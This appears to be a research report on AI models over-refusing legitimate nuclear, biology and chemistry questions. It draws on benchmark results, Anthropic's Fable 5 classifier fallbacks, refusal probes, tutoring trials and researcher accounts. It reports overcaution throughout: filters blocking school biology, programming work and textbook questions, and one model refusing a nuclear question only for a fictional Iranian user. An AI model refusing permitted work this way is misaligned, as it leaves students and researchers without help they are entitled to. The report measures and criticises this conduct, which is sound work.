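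The real figure is almost certainly far lower, because models make plenty of ordinary mistakes. On the numeric questions, the models were told to give only the number, with no reasoning, which makes long calculations harder. On the yes/no questions, the four best models, which came from two developers, all scored 79% or 80%, most likely because of shared causes such as hard questions or a few faulty answer keys. A language model wrote some of those questions from the textbook, and Yuchi and colleagues concede that it was an older model whose limits may have affected the questions' quality. Refusals could account for some of the remaining fifth, but the scores give no evidence of that.

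Mistral 7B scored 38% on the yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. Even a model that knew no physics should match that, so many of its replies probably failed for some other reason, such as the wrong format. The table gives only a single score, so any refusals can't be told apart from other failures.

The ceiling also may not hold for other models or for open questions. The nine models tested in *NuclearQAv2* include none from Google or from Anthropic, the one company known to have a nuclear classifier. The top scorer, gpt-oss-120B, is an open-weight model that anyone can run without the developer's filters, so its score may reflect only what it learned in training, with no safety classifier involved. Every question calls for a true-or-false, numerical or one-word response, so the test can't detect diluted answers, such as a vague paragraph in reply to a student's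 open question about delayed neutrons.

Somebody could rerun the 1,239 questions in an afternoon on newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but would need to record blocks separately from wrong answers. For example, in *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to nuclear physics that hides its questions in stories, Anthropic's content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Counting every block as a failure would have given one of the strongest models in the test a score of about 2%.

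The filters in that test were also sensitive to how the material was presented. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in their formal version but accepted some of the same material as prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, did not have this problem. Repeating the test with nuclear questions could produce the same problem if, for example, a filter treated a bare equation differently from a word problem. The new test would also need to separate technical faults from refusals. GPT-6 Astra had no blocked attempts on *EnigmaForge*, but 50 of its 600 attempts failed because of connection problems.

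### Exam questions for reactor operators

Hwang, Lee and Alam's work gives a much tighter limit, although they weren't studying refusals either. They wanted to train a small open-weight model to pass the written fundamentals exam that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used to give to reactor operators. To make the training material, they had Gemini 3 Flash explain step by step why the correct answers to thousands of questions from the Commission's question banks were right. With each question, they gave Gemini the four options, the correct answer and passages from official handbooks.

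Of 3,578 requests, one returned no explanation. Hwang and colleagues attributed this to a Gemini connection error and didn't try again. Many questions appear in the banks for both main types of US reactor, so there were about 2,755 different questions, by the paper's own counts. Even if the one failure was a block, the highest plausible block rate for questions like these is about 0.2%, by a version of the rule of three that allows for one error. This measurement used nuclear questions, and probably more than thirty times as many different harmless prompts as the Anthropic test.

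Refusals written as ordinary text could have been included among the "explanations", and the paper doesn't describe a check for that. It can't have happened often, because thousands of refusals would have been poor training material and the small model's exam score rose substantially. It got 52% of the questions right before it learned from the explanations, and almost 80% afterwards when it could also look things up in the handbooks.

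However, these were very safe nuclear questions. The banks cover plant components, thermodynamics and reactor theory, so many questions concern pumps, valves and steam. Each question also came with the correct answer, which left the model little to withhold. A criticality safety engineer who asks how closely to stack containers of plutonium solution doesn't supply the answer, and uses words that appear in far fewer innocent documents. The 0.2% limit is also for one Google model in 2026 and may not apply to Claude or GPT.

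Still, the result makes it unlikely that safeguards react to reactor vocabulary alone, since Gemini would then have failed on more than one request in 3,578. Any serious over-refusal of nuclear questions is probably concentrated in a narrower set of topics that these exams barely cover or omit, such as enrichment, plutonium chemistry and criticality safety in handling and storing nuclear material outside a reactor.

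### Refusal rates for whole products

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in general. The company wrote the requests, which covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the programming interface, which developers use to build products, and 0.49% on claude.ai, the public website. The website adds standing instructions to every conversation, which may explain the difference. If so, a student on the website could meet more refusals than a company that connects to the model directly.

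There is no separate figure for nuclear topics, and an average over 16 areas can hide a high refusal rate in one of them. If the areas were the same size and all the refusals on claude.ai fell in one area, the rate there would be 16 × 0.49%, or nearly 8%. The measure also counts only requests that the model "declined to engage with", so an answer that engages but leaves out a requested number would count as a success.

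Outside tests of the same model produced very different figures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model's measured refusal rate therefore ranges from 0.01% to almost 100%, depending on the questions and on what counts as a refusal. Similarly, Anthropic ranks Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model, but filters blocked it on 176 of the 600 *EnigmaForge* attempts, or 29%.

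A general refusal rate therefore barely helps predict the rate for nuclear questions. The gap between 0.01% and nearly 100% comes largely from Anthropic's choice to put its strictest filters on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The company states in the system card that it put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. The strictest filters don't cover nuclear physics, which is a reason to expect fewer blocks there.

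The little direct testing available is consistent with that. In an informal check in June 2026, The Verge asked Fable 5 about fission and fusion, and the model answered. A handful of general questions, with answers found in any encyclopaedia, can't establish a rate. But the same model was turning away nearly every biology question in the Vals AI tests, so its answers to The Verge are some evidence that its filters didn't block nuclear physics as a subject, at least at launch.

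### Reports from users

No system card, research paper or professional forum seems to contain a clearly documented case of a model refusing a legitimate nuclear question. General over-refusal benchmarks contain few or no nuclear prompts, so they provide little evidence either. The closest examples are the wrongly flagged conversations about the Middle East, but Anthropic hasn't said that any of those users was denied an answer.

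The lack of complaints about nuclear refusals is some evidence that they are uncommon, because people do complain when they are refused often. Biologists have filled forum threads with complaints, including one from a diabetes researcher whose conversation stalled at every turn. If models refused reactor physics questions at anything like the rate at which Fable 5 refused biology questions, nuclear engineering students in the United States would probably have posted a few complaints by now.

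But reports would be scarce even if refusals were fairly common in some parts of the field. The field is small, and many of its professionals can't send their real work to a commercial chatbot, so they never encounter refusals there. According to Hwang and colleagues, utilities and national laboratories routinely have rules against sending plant-related text to outside AI services. That leaves students, academics and small companies, and most of them respond to a refusal by rewording the question and moving on.

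Users may also be unable to tell that a refusal has happened. If a chat disappears halfway through a long job on old physics code, the cause could be a filter or a bug, and labels and error messages may be too vague to show which. A watered-down answer has no label or error message at all.

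## Can filters built for biology and chemistry block nuclear medicine?

They probably can, because nuclear medicine involves a lot of biology and chemistry. A radiopharmaceutical is a drug that carries a radioactive atom for imaging or treatment, and designing one includes designing the molecule that takes the atom to the tumour. A filter that blocks questions about drug design could therefore block questions about radiopharmaceuticals, even if it ignores the radioactivity. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters that blocked nearly all biology.

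### Why Anthropic blocked biology at launch

Fable 5 came out on 9 June with new filters for several subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this would happen for most requests about biology and chemistry, and that the filters flagged requests in less than 5% of sessions on average.

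Until then, Claude's filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried about well-funded groups doing dangerous research, and its models had become much better at real science. One test involved a virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein software without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

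Anthropic's system card describes another test of the same model, without the new filters. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that plans like these would normally take an average of 72.5 working days. Six teams are too few to show that the non-specialists were better, but the specialists had no visible advantage. That would be worrying if the task were to plan an attack.

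These results are good reasons to restrict research help, but they have little bearing on school biology. Anthropic blocked school biology deliberately, mainly to save time. In a later post, it explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Compared with a delay, the broad block did biologists very little harm, since they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way. They were worse off only than they would have been with a precise filter, which didn't exist yet. This defence is weaker for developers who connected their own software to Fable 5, because by default they got a refusal instead of an answer and had to switch on the handover to Opus themselves.

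### What scientists objected to

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a block on work that was mostly programming. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and wanted Fable 5 to plan its conversion from one programming language to another. He had already converted other programs from the same lab with Opus models. Fable 5's filter flagged the request at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The job needed no new biology, but the program's description was presumably full of biological terms.

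*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other users had sessions stop mid-task. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes Karpathy's remark and a complaint from Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, who mocked the model for refusing to help with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Neyshabur was mainly objecting to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, so his complaint shouldn't count as evidence about the biology filter.

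### A probe with 120 exam questions

The most useful independent test for medicine is a small one from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's filters (of 15) | True rates that fit the result |
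|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 | 30% to 75% |
| Computer security | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0% to 20% |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0% to 20% |

The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so neither the questions nor the software can explain the blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after intense exercise. In this setup, the user got an error message about Anthropic's usage policy instead of an answer from the weaker model.

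The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because each subject had only 15 questions. The filter blocked eight of the 15 college medicine questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 75%. The write-up emphasizes that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but if the filter treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. The difference between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance.

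The 36% figure reflects the choice of subjects more than the filter. If the probe had left out mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, the figure would have been 57%. With only school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, it would have been 71%. Adding thirty subjects like law and history would probably have lowered it to below 10%.

The first 15 questions in a subject also aren't a random sample, and none of the eight subjects was physics. The probe tested one client at one moment, and Anthropic has since changed the filter, which it can do without changing the model.

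The write-up calls the blocks a "mis-fire", but Anthropic says it chose to block the whole subject. If so, the probe mostly measured what the company chose to block. It doesn't show how well a filter can separate harmless questions from harmful ones when a developer wants it to, so these rates aren't a sound basis for predicting how a nuclear filter would perform.

### Did the filters also catch chemistry and physics?

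*Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), a blog post from Caura.ai, which sells AI governance, reports that Fable 5 refused four basic biology questions, including how a cell divides and how DNA differs from RNA. It answered the chemistry and physics questions, but these were as easy as asking for the formula for water.

Fable 5 probably refused harder chemistry questions much more often. Vals AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The difference is about 75 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Only 19 of the 198 questions are about biology, so at least 55 or so of those 75 must have been about chemistry or physics.

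Most of the 55 blocked questions were probably chemistry, because Anthropic's filter is designed to cover it. If all 55 were among GPQA Diamond's 93 chemistry questions, the filter blocked at least 59% of the chemistry, close to the 9 out of 15 (60%) in the probe. Some of the 55 may have been physics questions, though, and the published scores can't rule that out.

### How a low average can hide a blocked profession

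Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions and the probe's 15 out of 15 can both be right. Suppose that people hold 100,000 sessions with Fable 5 and that 4,000 of them involve biology or chemistry. (These numbers are invented.) The filters interrupt 90% of those 4,000, and 1% of the rest:

3,600 + 960 = 4,560 sessions, or about 4.6%.

The average looks low because most people were asking about something else. If 20 of the 4,000 sessions belonged to people who work in nuclear medicine, interrupting all 20 would add 0.5 percentage points to an average that would otherwise be 4.5% or 4.6%. A company could not tell from the overall figure whether the filters had interrupted those sessions.

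The average looks even better when people give up, because a radiochemist who goes back to an older model after a week of interruptions adds no more interrupted sessions to the count. A session that lost one answer also counts the same as a session that lost twenty.

Refusal rates are higher on tests with more science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which sets AI systems long tasks with checkable results. The model labelled science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through.

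### What changed in August, and what didn't

Anthropic loosened the biology filter on 7 August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked outside and internal experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biologists had used Fable 5 with the original filter for only about six weeks, because US export controls had made the model unavailable from 12 June until about the start of July.

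The company said that people would now see far fewer interruptions when they asked about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and that clinicians would get more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. The company wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still go to an Opus model, so a nurse or a student may notice most of the improvement while a drug chemist may notice none.

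Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's refusals "remain frequent" on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. The bioinformatics company LatchBio found that the model still refused harmless biology tasks as well as dangerous ones. On several of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. In 40% of these cases, the model had opened a file in a format commonly used for single-cell data, so the file's contents, rather than the original request, may have triggered the filter.

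Anthropic kept the same division for version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as the company's most capable model for life-science research, available only to vetted organisations. Fable 5.2, the version for everyone else, still has strong biology safeguards. Drug designers without access to Mythos should probably expect to trigger the filter.

Users now lose less when Fable hands over a simple question. Since August, it has passed biology requests to Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions without passing them on. Opus 5 scored 56.6% on a broad test of very hard questions, against 60.9% for Fable 5.1. The gap was much wider on long scientific computing tasks, at 29.0% against 52.6%. The Fable 5.1 scores come from Anthropic and include tasks that it handed over, so the real gaps may be larger.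 The weaker model is nearly as good for a student, but a researcher with a week-long modelling problem could get much worse results.

### Which nuclear medicine questions are exposed?

None of these tests reports a separate result for nuclear medicine, so what follows is inference.

Drug design is the part of nuclear medicine most exposed to these filters. A drug that delivers lutetium-177 to prostate cancer, for example, has a radioactive atom, a chemical cage that holds the atom, and a small molecule that binds to a protein on the cancer cells. A chemist might want to alter the molecule so that it leaves the kidneys faster but still binds to the tumour as tightly. This is molecular design, which Anthropic names as restricted. One of Anthropic's examples of what its vetted-access model Mythos 5.1 could do was designing proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. The chemist's question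 requires much the same skill, so Fable would very likely pass it to Opus.

It is harder to predict whether the filter will block questions about radiation damage. Doctors need to know how much radiation the kidneys and bone marrow can tolerate before a treatment does lasting harm. Research on this shares terms such as "toxicity", "lethal dose" and "safe limit" with the study of poisons, so the filter may block it, but Anthropic retrained the filter to let clinical questions through. It will probably allow a question about one patient's next treatment but block the same question about mice that received an experimental compound, because that looks more like drug development.

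Isotope producers depend mostly on chemistry. To make lutetium-177, a producer can irradiate ytterbium in a reactor and then separate the two metals, which behave almost identically. Anthropic's August announcement gives a figure for biology but none for chemistry, although the original filter covered both. Producers therefore can't assume that the filter now blocks their questions less often.

Simple dose arithmetic, such as how much technetium-99m is left in a syringe, should rarely be affected unless an earlier question in the same conversation has triggered a fallback. Programming work is more likely to be affected. A program that calculates radiation doses contains the names of organs and tumours and may read files of cell data. Patro's experience and LatchBio's results suggest that such material can trigger a filter even when the task is ordinary programming.

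In all these cases, the biology and chemistry filter is more likely to be the obstacle than Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which the company has described only as a monitoring tool. A nuclear medicine researcher who doesn't get an answer from Fable may blame the word "radioactive" when "binding affinity" triggered the filter.

Anthropic's reason for the block applies much better to some of these questions than to others. In its tests for chemical weapons, experts found the model especially helpful for choosing among candidate molecules while balancing several properties. Radiopharmaceutical chemists do similar work when they balance how tightly a molecule binds against how quickly it leaves the body. A filter can't always tell drug design from weapon design from the question alone, which is why Anthropic relies on checking who the user is. The argument for blocking is weak for questions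 about kidney dose limits or the strength of a syringe, because the answers are already in clinical guidelines and wouldn't help anyone design a weapon.

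## What do students and teachers lose when a model declines?

When a model declines a nuclear question, a student with a textbook and a lecturer probably loses a few minutes, but a student with neither may go without the answer. A watered-down reply may leave that second student believing something false. Nobody seems to have measured these losses in a trial. The nearest evidence comes from trials that gave some students an AI tutor and others none, and their results conflict.

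### Uses in nuclear courses

Published accounts of AI in nuclear courses are mostly about teachers. Eduardo Farfan's group at Kennesaw State University in Georgia used language models to write exam questions for two upper-level courses, Nuclear Reactor Simulation and Nuclear Fuel Cycle. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Academic Assessment Design in Nuclear Engineering Education* reports that once the group had found good prompts, the questions consistently met the courses' objectives, though an expert still had to catch occasional errors. The abstract mentions no refusals, but there may have been some, because a group refining its prompts could reword a refused one without recording the refusal.

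Two related Kennesaw State projects, *Empowering the Next Generation of Nuclear Engineers* and *Embracing AI in Nuclear Engineering Education*, cover teaching tools for the fuel cycle course and AI-generated quizzes, lectures and slides. The course follows uranium from the mine to finished reactor fuel, including enrichment, so its teachers are probably more likely than most to have a model refuse a request.

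These teachers lose some time when a model refuses, but not much else, since someone who teaches enrichment can write the exam question by hand and will notice if the model's version is too weak. Refusals do more harm in a tool that a teacher builds for other people. North Carolina State University has developed an AI instructor called CORA for trainee operators of its PULSTAR reactor. It combines a fine-tuned language model with the reactor's own procedures. Nothing suggests that CORA declines reactor questions, but if a tool like it did, every trainee would go without the same answers.

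Evidence on students comes from engineering courses and from university courses more generally. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) surveyed 601 engineering students in 2023 and 862 in 2024, and found that they increasingly used chatbots for learning, coding and writing. Students in the physics and chemistry group were more likely than others to never use chatbots, though that may have changed since.

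Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that about 74% of requests logged by a University of Maryland study assistant in autumn 2025 asked for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11% were for practice and test preparation, and under 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. If nuclear students ask for similar things, they mostly want the explanations and numbers that a diluted answer leaves out.

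### What a diluted answer removes

A reactor's multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the one before. In a standard exercise, k rises from 1 to 1.001, and the student has to find the reactor period, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

The first step is the reactivity, written ρ:

ρ = (k − 1) ÷ k = 0.001 ÷ 1.001 ≈ 0.001.

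The second step needs two facts about delayed neutrons. Their share of all fission neutrons, β, is 0.0065 for uranium-235. Their decay constant, λ, is about 0.08 per second, meaning that roughly 8% of the fragments waiting to release a neutron do so each second. The period is then

T ≈ (β − ρ) ÷ (λ × ρ) = (0.0065 − 0.001) ÷ (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds.

The formula works because the prompt neutrons, the ones that fission releases at once, can't keep the reaction going alone. They multiply by only 1.001 × 0.9935 ≈ 0.9945 per generation, so without the latecomers the chain would die out. The power can grow only as fast as the fragments decay, and the ten-thousandth of a second between prompt generations drops out of the formula. (A fuller calculation, with six groups of delayed neutrons instead of one average, gives a somewhat shorter period.)

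A student who has never heard of delayed neutrons would treat every neutron as prompt and divide 0.0001 seconds by 0.001.

| What the student assumes | Period | Time for power to double |
|---|---|---|
| All neutrons are prompt | 0.1 s | 0.07 s |
| Delayed share of 0.0065 (uranium-235) | 69 s | 48 s |
| Delayed share of 0.005 (older fuel with plutonium), same decay constant | 50 s | 35 s |

The first row is wrong by a factor of nearly 700. It would also mislead the student about how people control reactors, since it suggests that safety depends on machinery that reacts within hundredths of a second. The student would miss a safety limit too. Raising the reactivity from 0.001 to 0.005 shortens the period from 69 seconds to under four, and as the reactivity approaches 0.0065, the delayed neutrons stop slowing the reaction. Operators stay well below that point, and a student can't learn why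 from an answer that omits β.

An answer that mentions delayed neutrons but gives no values does less damage. The student can't finish the problem but knows what to look up. Models rarely refuse plain textbook questions, so this example illustrates the harm dilution could do and isn't evidence that dilution is common.

Students may not notice when a model leaves something out. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1 to mechanics and electricity problems. The students accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time and rejected the correct ones 21.1% of the time, which suggests healthy suspicion, although accuracy was lower among those who used AI more often. But these students knew they had to look for errors. When a model omits information,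 every sentence in its answer can still be true, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Does losing AI help harm learning?

Some nuclear educators doubt that AI helps students. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI* quotes one who called critical thinking the key skill for students entering the industry and didn't believe that AI helps develop it. If that is right, a refusal might even benefit a student.

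The trials give this view some support. They report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread.

The largest gain for school pupils came from a trial in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which had 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Gemini in half their lessons, with pupils working in pairs, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. Scores in the Gemini classes rose 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

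*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen year groups practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial mathematics sessions. Their gains were small, about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, and similar to earlier estimates for the website without the tutor. The typical student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, so occasional refusals would have made little difference there.

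Access to an AI study assistant seems to have hurt students at Maryland. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 undergraduates in total, to teach with or without the assistant, which was based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in those with the assistant. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 SD, which is weaker evidence. Students with the assistant also participated much less in online coursework, by 0.90 SD. That measure includes handing in assignments, so part of the difference in grades may reflect missing work rather than weaker understanding.

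A larger university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools for applied science and mathematics courses with 7,200 students. Scores on exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' control over the tools. That may be part of the explanation, but Maryland's instructors also chose the course materials and could switch the assistant between direct answers and tutoring.

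The conflict matters because the effect of a refusal depends on how students were using the tutor. They learn a little less if it was helping them, but a refusal could send them back to the lecturer or the problem sheet if they were using it instead of doing the coursework.

Good tutors also withhold answers deliberately. Only 2% of Gemini's messages in Sierra Leone gave direct solutions, while 76% asked guiding questions. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier study in which school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it, while a version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Over-refusal differs from tutoring because it withholds information the student needs to work out the answer. A tutor can lead a student towards 69 seconds by asking "what fraction of the neutrons arrive late?", but the student will be stuck if a safeguard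 withholds that fraction.

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) is the closest test of partly withheld help. In the experiment, 334 university students prepared for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor that became available only after some independent reading, or with a tutor available throughout. Tutoring raised scores by 0.23 SD, and unrestricted access beat restricted access by 0.21 SD, so even delaying help can lower scores. But the restricted group eventually got full answers, which a student facing a refusal might not.

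None of these trials varied how often the tutor refused, and none reports results for nuclear engineering. An illustrative calculation shows why such an effect would be hard to see. Suppose a tutor adds 0.3 SD over a course, a safeguard blocks 2% of questions, and learning falls in proportion. The loss is

0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 SD.

Detecting that reliably would take more than 400,000 students in each group. If the safeguard blocked 30% of questions, which is conceivable in a course on enrichment, the loss would be 0.09 SD. A trial would then need nearly 4,000 students in total, more than the roughly 3,060 upper-year undergraduates and graduate students in the 2022 US count. The proportional assumption could also be wrong. A student who never learns about delayed neutrons will struggle with all the later material that depends on them, but looking them up after a refusal may help a student remember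 them better.

The trials don't show that refusals harm learning on average. The effect could be a small loss, no loss or a small benefit, depending on how students use the tutor and what they do when it declines.

### Students without a department

How much a student loses depends heavily on what other help is available. A human tutor seems to fully replace the model for at least some material. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. An undergraduate in a nuclear department can ask a lecturer, a teaching assistant or a classmate.

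Many people have no nuclear engineering department to turn to. UP Diliman, in the Philippines, ran an *Interest Survey* until February 2026 to find out who might want a master's degree in nuclear engineering, as part of an effort to revive its programme. Even in the United States, two of the 35 programmes in ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey*, at Cincinnati and Maine, had closed or were closing.

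The trials don't establish how much such students gain from AI. Stronger pupils benefited most in Sierra Leone, and at Maryland the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university. Less advantaged students might therefore have less to lose from a refusal, but all of the students in these trials had teachers. Someone learning reactor physics alone may have no other source of explanation when a model refuses.

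A second model is often the easiest substitute. An open-weight model did as well as the best commercial one on the *NuclearQAv2* textbook questions. A student can try it in minutes if they realise the first answer was incomplete.

There is some evidence that a user's background can lead to refusals. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short invented biography of the user. One question asked which radioactive process is used by nuclear power plants and one type of nuclear bomb. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer when the biography described an Iranian with little schooling, replying that such information "would be illegal and unethical", but answered correctly for everyone else. This case is important even though the user was fictional, because almost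 no other refusals of harmless nuclear questions have been documented.

Across all topics, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, 3.8% from highly educated foreign users, and 3.6% when given no biography. A doctoral student in Tehran would therefore have had much less trouble than a self-taught beginner. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the biographies were caricatures. Current models may well behave better, but MIT News' *Study* notes that chatbots increasingly remember personal details between conversations, so a model can now have a biography of the user without anyone typing one in.

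Asking in a language other than English doesn't consistently make refusals more likely. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. But *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a small older model, Mistral 7B, refused about 62% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. *PowerBench* (2026) cites other work that found no clear gap between English and African languages. None of these tests was about nuclear physics. Students are more predictably at a disadvantage after a refusal, because explaining a legitimate purpose often gets a fuller answer, and that is harder in a language they are still learning.

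### Could refusals put people off the field?

No published study seems to have tested whether refusals discourage people from entering nuclear engineering. The effect is plausible for beginners, who may not realize, as an enrolled student would, that the subject is legitimate and the model has made a mistake. A 16-year-old who asks how a nuclear power station works and reads that explaining it would be illegal might conclude that nuclear physics is forbidden, or that asking about it looks suspicious.

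Refusals probably discourage few people from studying nuclear engineering at present. Models usually answer general questions about fission, and Kansas State and Wisconsin–Madison have reported strong enrolment while chatbots were spreading. Those figures are weak evidence, however, because new reactor projects and better job prospects could easily hide a small number of people who lost interest.

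A survey could identify some of these losses. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA offers survey for young people* describes a questionnaire, open until the end of 2024, that asked current students and people who had graduated in the past 20 years why they had joined the nuclear field and what made them stay or leave. A later round could add a question about AI refusals, but it would have to reach beyond the field's students and graduates to include people whom a refusal had put off at school.

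## What do reactor researchers and small companies lose?

Reactor researchers and small companies probably lose little when a model refuses to answer a single question, but they could lose a night's work when it refuses partway through an automated simulation. No paper seems to document such a loss in reactor research. Researchers mostly report other obstacles, such as export controls, secret data and models that don't know the specialised software. Some of these are easy to mistake for refusals.

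### Fourteen teams at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, fourteen teams spent 1 May 2025 trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on their own research problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025), an early record of nuclear researchers using commercial models, describes what each team tried and what went wrong.

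The models were good at planning and at summarising literature. One fusion team wrote a concept paper in a few hours. Another team had ChatGPT plan corrosion experiments for two types of advanced reactor, and got a plausible programme with a budget of $12.2 million. However, the budget covered seven sodium corrosion experiments, while ChatGPT had listed ten.

The AI tools were much worse at detail. ChatGPT suggested that one team cool its fusion reactor with fluid moving at 50,000 metres per second, and made up citations for the team's white paper. Another team, studying how to raise the power of an existing reactor, wanted input files for SCALE and COBRA-TF, two specialised simulation codes. The team supplied user manuals and sample files, but the results were still "very far from functional". No team finished the day with code ready for real use.

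None of the fourteen teams reports a refusal. One lists unexplained "sensitivity issues" among its difficulties, but these may be technical, since another team uses a similar heading for noise in microscope images. Several teams complain that answers stayed general, more likely because the models lacked the knowledge than because they diluted their answers. The models were just as vague about turning laser scans of a building into a computer geometry, a task that doesn't resemble weapons work.

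The record is only mildly reassuring. Six of the fourteen teams worked on fusion and five others on corrosion, cracking or other damage to materials, so few of their questions would have sounded dangerous. The workshop also took place three months before Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier.

### Questions that nobody asked

The team that planned the corrosion experiments met few technical limitations, but it had "deliberately avoided asking about export-controlled or otherwise sensitive topics". It asked about OpenMC, an open-source code for simulating neutrons, rather than MCNP or Shift, which are export-controlled. It expected worse answers about those two because less information about them is public. Another team asked about Shift and got a useful research plan, so naming an export-controlled code did not by itself cause a refusal.

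Self-censorship like this hides costs because a refusal rate covers only the questions that people send. In a hypothetical example, a team has 100 questions and doesn't send the 20 that sound most sensitive. The model refuses one of the other 80, so the measured rate is 1.25%. If it would also have refused half of the 20, the rate for all 100 questions would have been 11%. The team goes without 21 answers, but the log records only one refusal. A stricter filter could lower the measured rate if people stop asking the questions it blocks.

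Over-refusal didn't cause all 21 missing answers, though. The Oak Ridge team doesn't explain why it avoided sensitive topics, but the law and the laboratory's own rules are more likely reasons than fear of a refusal, and they would have applied even if ChatGPT answered everything. If a researcher stops asking about plutonium after three refusals, the lost answers are a cost of over-refusal. A log looks the same whether rules or refusals stopped the questions, so only the researcher can say which did.

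### How one refusal can stop a night's work

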